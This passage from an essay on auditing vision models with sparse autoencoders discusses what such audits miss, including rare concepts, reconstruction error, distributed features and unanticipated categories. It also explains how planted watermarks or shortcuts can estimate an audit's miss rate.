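An audit can miss concepts that are rare in its images. If one web image in 100,000 shows a concept, a random sample of 50,000 has a 61% chance of not containing it. The SAE may also lack a feature for a concept that was rare in its training images. Klotz and colleagues looked for features that matched birds with purple underparts, which are very rare in their dataset. None of the four images that most strongly activated the matched features showed such a bird.

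Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, provide a broader test. They trained SAEs and linear classifiers on ImageNet photographs, then tested the classifiers on other kinds of image:

| Test images | CLIP | CLIP with SAE | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 79.7% | 81.9% | 83.2% | 83.8% |
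| Unusually difficult photographs | 42.1% | 39.6% | 58.2% | 61.8% |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 57.5% | 55.8% | 75.2% | 66.3% |

SAE features cannot contain more information than the embedding they come from, but they can make that information easier for a linear classifier to use, which probably explains the gain on ImageNet. Olson and colleagues emphasise such gains, but the losses matter more to an auditor, especially DINOv2's nine-point drop on artistic images. This drop suggests that an SAE trained on photographs can discard information about other kinds of image, although the classifiers were also trained only on photographs, which may have contributed to the drop.

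A second probing dataset would reduce this gap. The auditor could start with the images that the SAE reconstructs worst, because these are the most likely to show something it has no feature for.

**Information in the reconstruction error.** An auditor who looks only at features misses the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In *Prisma*'s Top-K SAEs for the class token, this error grows from 4% of the variance in the second layer to 16% in the last layer, which produces the embedding. The loss may barely affect accuracy on ordinary classification. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), an SAE for CLIP left about 15% of the variance unexplained, but a linear probe on its features still picked the right one of 100 classes about 85% of the time. A faint signal such as a watermark could be almost entirely in the reconstruction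 error.

The auditor can check this by training a linear probe on the reconstruction error alone. If the probe detects watermarks, a search through the features may miss them.

**A concept can be spread over many features.** Klotz and colleagues let up to 20 features of a CLIP SAE represent each of 312 bird attributes. Half the attributes used five features or fewer. The researchers thought the few that needed more than ten had probably not been learned properly. The features matched to "orange upperparts" mostly responded to birds with orange *under*parts. An auditor who examined these features one at a time would label them "orange" and could not tell whether CLIP also encodes where the colour is.

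An auditor can compare the features with a probe on the whole layer. If the probe detects orange upperparts much better than any small group of features does, the layer contains information that the feature-by-feature search cannot find. This comparison works only for concepts the auditor can name, but a large gap across many of them would suggest that the search also misses information about concepts the auditor cannot name.

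An audit with fixed categories cannot rule out a category that nobody thought to include. Klotz and colleagues note that their method cannot match a feature to a concept missing from the annotations. They suspect that some of the unmatched features respond to backgrounds or simple visual properties, which many shortcuts involve. Fixing the categories before anyone sees the images stops the auditor from adapting them to the results, but it also prevents anyone from adding a new one. It is therefore best to combine fixed categories with free descriptions.

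Two people who write their descriptions independently can also estimate how many patterns both have missed. Suppose one lists 40 patterns and the other 30, with 20 on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's patterns, so their 30 are probably about half of the total, which would be about 60. Together they have found 50, so they have missed about ten. The true number missed is probably higher, because people tend to overlook the same things.

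### Planting concepts with known answers

The most direct way to measure how much an audit misses is to hide something for the auditor to find. To test the SAE and the labelling, a colleague could add a small watermark to some of the probing images. To test whether the audit can find a learned shortcut, the colleague could train a copy of CLIP on images in which one class always appears with a particular cue, like the colourful patches in the skin lesion experiment described earlier. Running the same search with a random SAE, like those of Korznikov and colleagues, would show whether the trained features contributed anything.

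The arithmetic is the same as for images. An auditor who finds all 20 planted concepts could still have a miss rate of up to 14%. An auditor who finds 15 of them has an estimated miss rate of 25%, with a confidence interval from 9% to 49%. Real shortcuts are probably harder to find than planted ones, because a person had to think of the planted ones.

Klotz and colleagues made paired synthetic images that could be used for this. They kept 2,933 pairs of birds that differ in one attribute and 2,534 pairs of scenes with and without one kind of object. Producing reliable answers took a lot of work. People rejected 36% of the scene pairs that had passed an automatic check, mostly because part of the object was still visible.

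The edits also switched features on or off that were matched to attributes nobody had meant to change, in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. The researchers consider this low, but it could give an auditor many false leads. Their test also starts from features already matched to a concept, so it does not measure whether someone would have discovered the concept unaided.

The 50 known spurious cues in Dreyer and colleagues' ImageNet test set allow a check that takes less work. An auditor who has not seen the list could search for shortcuts and then count how many of the 50 they found.

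### Why search if nothing can be excluded?

Many researchers have lost enthusiasm for SAEs. Peng and colleagues mention that Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs lower priority after they did worse than simple baselines, but argue that those baselines did better at detecting or controlling known concepts, and that finding unknown concepts is a different task with different requirements.

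Once a search has suggested a concept, the researcher can label images or texts for it directly and no longer needs the feature. A feature that fires on only half of the images showing a concept is a poor detector, but it can still suggest the concept to a researcher. One study that Peng and colleagues discuss used SAE features to generate hypotheses about what makes people click on news headlines. It produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and raters found them more helpful. The finding about red in the skin images would still hold even if the SAE had missed many other cues.

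This is a good argument for doing such audits, but it doesn't justify trusting one that finds nothing. An auditor can expose a false lead by running an experiment, but nothing in the audit shows which concepts it missed. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge the view that the most important problems involve known concepts. An auditor who has to find out whether a hiring tool responds to race should start with a probe and with pairs of images that differ in race and as little else as possible.

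The two methods work best together, because once a search has discovered a concept, the auditor can collect labelled images of it, train a probe and check the next version of the model for it.
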